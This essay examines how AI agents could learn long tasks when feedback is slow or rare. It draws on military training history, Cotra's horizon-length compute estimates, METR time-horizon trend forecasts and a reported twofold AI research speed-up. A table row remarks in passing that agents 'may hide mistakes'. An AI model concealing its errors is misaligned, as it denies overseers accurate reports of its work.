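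The American war with Iran that began in February 2026 has revived the argument about Millennium Challenge. A writer in Just Security argues that the United States repeated the errors it made in the game by striking first and relying on conventional firepower against an enemy that doesn't fight conventionally. Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, published *America Lost an Infamous Wargame to Iran. That's Why We're Winning Now* (2026) on 9 March, only ten days into the war. It argues instead that losing the game had helped American forces prepare.

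By June the war also illustrated Rosen's point about measures of success. An article in CIMSEC's *Iran War Series* (2026) reports that American ships had an almost perfect record of intercepting Iranian missiles, drones and small boats, yet the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed on 4 March, was still shut. The Navy's preparation would look successful if judged by interceptions, but much less so if judged by how many merchant ships got through.

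### Limits that agents could escape

Some of the difficulties that companies and armed forces have in learning come from the people who have to learn, while others come from the evidence and would affect any learner.

| Difficulty | Where it comes from | Could AI agents avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each newcomer has to gain experience | The learners | Largely, because every copy can start with the same training |
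| Experienced people leave and skills fade | The learners | Largely, if the developer keeps the model and its records |
| Leaders protect their past decisions | The learners | Partly, because agents have no careers but may hide mistakes |
| Vivid cases get too much weight | The learners | Partly, because famous cases also fill the training text |
| Major wars and launches are rare | The evidence | No |
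| Several possible causes change together | The evidence | Only where developers can change one and run the task again |
| Enemies and competitors adapt | The evidence | No |

The agents' biggest advantage is that they can be copied. Every new pilot has to get through those dangerous first ten missions, but a developer could train one agent on them and copy it. Agents could also avoid some of the Air Force's problems with staffing and rank. Its rotation policy kept replacing experienced pilots with new ones, and criticism of its wartime training stayed muted until the late 1970s because many of the generals responsible still held senior posts.

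Copies of an agent are less useful for working out what went wrong. A review benefits from people who saw different parts of the battle and interpret them differently. Copies could also observe different parts, but they would probably make many of the same mistakes in interpreting them. A developer might get better reviews by using several different models or by including people.

Training on every recorded case has limits as well. A model that had read everything written about the air war over Vietnam still couldn't separate Topgun's effect from the effects of better missiles and more experienced pilots if the records didn't contain the necessary comparisons. Running more copies of the model wouldn't supply those comparisons, but records of individual flights might, and agents could search those records much faster than historians can.

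People can sometimes learn from a single case because they understand how its parts fit together. An officer can know that a platoon can't give covering fire from a position it hasn't reached without seeing a hundred battles. Language models have learned many such causal relationships from text, but they may not apply them reliably during a long task, just as the agent teams that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied overlooked signs of their own errors.

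Simulation could help here even if it were too crude to train an agent for a real war. A developer could show an agent the record of a simulated battle, ask it why one side lost, and replay the battle many times with the supposed cause removed. If the agent blamed a platoon's late arrival, the replays would have that platoon arrive on time. This would give the agent quick feedback on its explanations, and it could practise on thousands of different battles. The agent would still have to apply this skill to real wars, where nobody can test an explanation by replaying events.

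## What timeline forecasts assume about long tasks

Anyone who forecasts when AI will match human experts has to assume something about how agents will learn long tasks. Some forecasters state this assumption as a number that readers can change, while others leave it implicit in a trend line. Several now also expect AI to remove the difficulty of learning long tasks by inventing better ways to learn.

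### Cotra's effective horizon length

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The estimate starts from the computing power of the human brain. In the version that Epoch AI summarises, the central calculation amounts to

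C = F × D × H

C is the training computation, measured in FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). F is the FLOP the model uses for each second of experience, and D is the number of samples it needs, which grows with model size. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra gave examples of what counts as one sample. For a language model, it can be a single word. For an agent playing the video game StarCraft, it can be a ten-minute game that ends in a win or a loss. At the extreme, it is an animal's whole life, where the only feedback is whether the animal reproduced.

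Suppose a model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, Cotra's middle estimate, and needs 10¹⁵ samples. Training takes 10³¹ FLOP if each sample lasts one second, and 3,600 times as much, or 3.6 × 10³⁴ FLOP, if each lasts an hour. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

Cotra didn't know which length was right, so the report spread its bets.

| Effective horizon length | Typical training computation | Weight in the forecast |
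|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |

Cotra gave the other 35% to different ways of estimating the computation and to the possibility that every estimate was too low. The resulting median was about 2050. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty, and warned in the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the figures were "very much in flux".

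A longer horizon pushes the forecast date back by the time it takes for the extra computation to become affordable. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than expected. A 3,600-fold increase takes 6.4 years at the slower rate and 3.5 years at the faster one.

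This calculation leaves out time spent waiting for results. If an agent does 200 hours of work on a product launch and the sales figures arrive nine months later, the wait uses no computation, so it adds nothing to C. Cotra told Filan that the forecast mostly covered when the computation would be affordable, and that a lack of data or training environments could cause further delay.

Multiplying by H may also exaggerate the cost of longer tasks. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested this with a model that labelled handwritten digits. Every label earned an immediate reward, but the researchers varied how many earlier labels also got credit for it, which made credit assignment harder without changing the task. The number of samples the model needed to reach 99% accuracy roughly followed

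samples = a + b × h

where h is the artificial horizon, which they varied from 1 to 256. The constant a covers the difficulty of the task itself, and b covers the confusion about credit. If a were a million and b a thousand, going from a horizon of 1 to 3,600 would multiply the samples by about 4.6 instead of 3,600. The increase becomes proportional only once the second term is much larger than the first.

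The digits were unrelated to one another, so the model never had to explore or wait for a rare success. Having to do either could make real long tasks much harder than the formula implies. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether the first term ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks.

In 2022, Cotra brought her median forecast forward to about 2040, partly because she had changed her mind about whether training would require long tasks. In the 2020 report, she had assumed that a transformative model would probably need to learn new skills efficiently, and that teaching it to do so would take long training episodes. She now thought that models trained on short tasks might speed up AI research first, since code gives quick feedback, and that efficient learning could come later.

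METR's time horizon measures the length of task an agent can finish, while Cotra's effective horizon length, H, is the amount of experience behind each useful training signal. Astral Codex Ten argues that METR's measurements have since ruled out an H of seconds, because agents can already do much longer tasks. But an agent that practised ten-minute exercises and then finished day-long projects would have a long time horizon and a short H. If skills transfer well, H can stay small while time horizons keep growing.

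### Extending the trend

Many recent forecasts extend METR's time-horizon trend instead. If the horizon doubles every d months, the wait for a longer one is

months = d × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

The table applies this to tasks that take a person a month (167 hours) or a year (2,000 hours). The first four rows start from METR's 27 hours. The last row starts from 2.4 hours, the figure implied by OpenAI's success rates on its own researchers' jobs. That figure roughly doubled every five months.

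| Assumption | Wait for month-long tasks | Wait for year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 9 months | 22 months |
| Doubling every 7 months | 18 months | 43 months |
| 3.6 months, each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 9 months | 17 months |
| 3.6 months, each doubling 10% longer than the last | 10 months | 29 months |
| OpenAI's internal jobs, doubling every 5 months | 31 months | 49 months |

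A feedback bottleneck would make each doubling take longer than the last, as in the fourth row. The effect on month-long tasks would be too small to notice for some time, so a smooth trend on tasks of up to a day doesn't rule out a bottleneck on year-long tasks.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, leaned towards the opposite assumption, that each doubling would take less time than the last. The reasoning is that an agent may need fewer new skills to go from one-year tasks to two-year tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. In the table's third row, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months, so the length of a task would no longer limit the agent. The forecast behind the scenario also allowed extra time for the ways real work is harder than benchmarks, including the lack of outside feedback.

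Others have expected slower growth. In 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* assumed a doubling every 170 days and forecast 80% success on month-long tasks in about four years. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January 2026 update, predicted that the tenfold yearly growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR's November measurement still implies about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hasn't appeared yet.

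Forecasters also have to decide how far benchmarks are from real work. A constant gap matters less than one might expect. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that agents' horizon was about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks, though he had expected it to be about four times longer. If agents improve on both kinds of task at METR's latest rate, a 20-fold gap equals only 16 months of progress. A widening gap matters much more, because forecasters then need a different doubling time for each kind of work.

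### A twofold speed-up at Anthropic

In November 2026 the debate shifted from the length of tasks to the speed of AI research. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

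On the main measurement, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

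Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. So the assessment is good evidence that AI speeds up progress on checkable work, but weak evidence on whether agents are learning any faster to do work whose results are slow to arrive or open to dispute.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and the growth of computing power hasn't changed, so doubling the total means finding algorithmic improvements two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to

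√(labour × experiments)

With the same experiments, making research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve. This is weak support, because METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

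Cotra's formula also includes feedback, in the form of the experiments researchers use to find out whether their ideas work. In the formula, ten times the labour with the same experiments makes research only 3.2 times as fast. If experiments mattered more, and labour had an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, research would be only twice as fast.

### From 2027 to 2040

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, responded to METR's assessment within days. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers that AI is speeding up progress to 1.7 times the pace it would otherwise have. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that pace by November was under 4% in even their most aggressive forecast.

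All of these forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Their methods give somewhat different dates. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027. Extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. A fuller model, restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, has a median of February 2027. The date is later if the scenarios must also have a slower pace in May 2026.

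The feedback problem affects these forecasts through their assumptions about research taste. In the fuller model's median scenario, AI matches a typical researcher's taste in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI researchers' complaints about their agents' judgement, or with METR's finding that none of the evaluations that models designed were useful. If taste improves more slowly than benchmark scores because feedback on it is slower, a forecast of 2027 is too early.

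Dwarkesh Patel argued for about a year and a half that models learn poorly on the job, which limits their usefulness. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

Patel still thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything, but he no longer thinks they have to catch up before progress accelerates. He changed his mind because AI solved hard mathematics problems by persistently trying ideas and combining results from neighbouring fields. He thinks AI research mostly needs the same abilities, because companies care more about whether a method works than why.

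Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil says the main disagreement is over a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving itself very quickly with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and thinks the evidence is too weak to support a higher estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%.

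The two forecasts differ less than their headline dates do, because a superhuman AI researcher is a much narrower achievement than full automation. Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Revenue is a rough check that doesn't depend on graders, because customers stop paying for work they can't use. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Some people who expect long timelines argue that very fast revenue growth usually slows, but so far it has sped up. Much of that revenue could still come from work that is easy to check, such as programming.

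### Would automated research remove the bottleneck?

Kokotajlo thinks the feedback problem won't last. He expects weaknesses such as inefficient learning from data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has automated AI research. On this view, agents that are good at AI research can invent learning methods that get much more out of a few slow results, without first mastering year-long tasks.

The argument works best if AI research has fast feedback, and much of it does. A researcher can train a small model, change one thing and train it again, and the prediction error on unseen text gives a reliable score. Patel adds that developers can tell whether a learning method is better in many ways, such as by measuring how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Such a test takes hours and directly measures learning from few attempts, which is the ability agents lack on long tasks.

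Cindy Wu, a critic in the same discussion, objects that someone has to define a measure before AI can improve it, and that defining good measures is most of the work. Patel replies that real breakthroughs improve results on many measures at once. For example, researchers built the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images. Checking many measures makes it harder to mistake a trick for a breakthrough, but only if they cover the skill that matters. A model could master every new video game quickly and still misjudge which customers will come back after a refund.

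Researchers also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. This works well in pretraining, where error falls predictably as models grow, but reinforcement learning is less predictable. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that average reward, the usual measure, did not extrapolate reliably to larger training runs. A score based on comparing agents with one another did extrapolate well, but according to the paper, such laws should not be expected in every environment. The research most relevant to long tasks may therefore have some of the least reliable quick feedback.

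Researchers get slower feedback on their choice of research direction than on an experiment. Showing that an approach was worth pursuing may take months of work and one very large training run, and an abandoned approach may never get a fair test. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher whom Patel cites, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. That suggests tireless agents could find overlooked combinations of existing ideas, but also that expert researchers can miss the best direction for two years even with plenty of quick experiments.

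Human researchers still choose many of the research directions at Anthropic, so the speed-up there isn't evidence that agents can choose them well, though it does show that research can go much faster before they learn to. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But as agents take over more of the experiments, people's choices of direction could become the slowest part of the work, and the forecasts for 2027 depend on AI taking over those choices too.

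Even a perfect learning method couldn't produce evidence that doesn't exist yet. Suppose automated research produces an AI that learns extremely well at the end of 2027, but the AI needs two rounds of real product launches to correct its assumptions about shoppers. If each round takes a year, it won't finish correcting them until the end of 2029, however fast it thinks. It might match human managers well before then, because they also have only a few launches to learn from. Forecasts of when AI will far surpass experts at such work should therefore include this wait, though forecasts of when it will equal them can leave most of it out.
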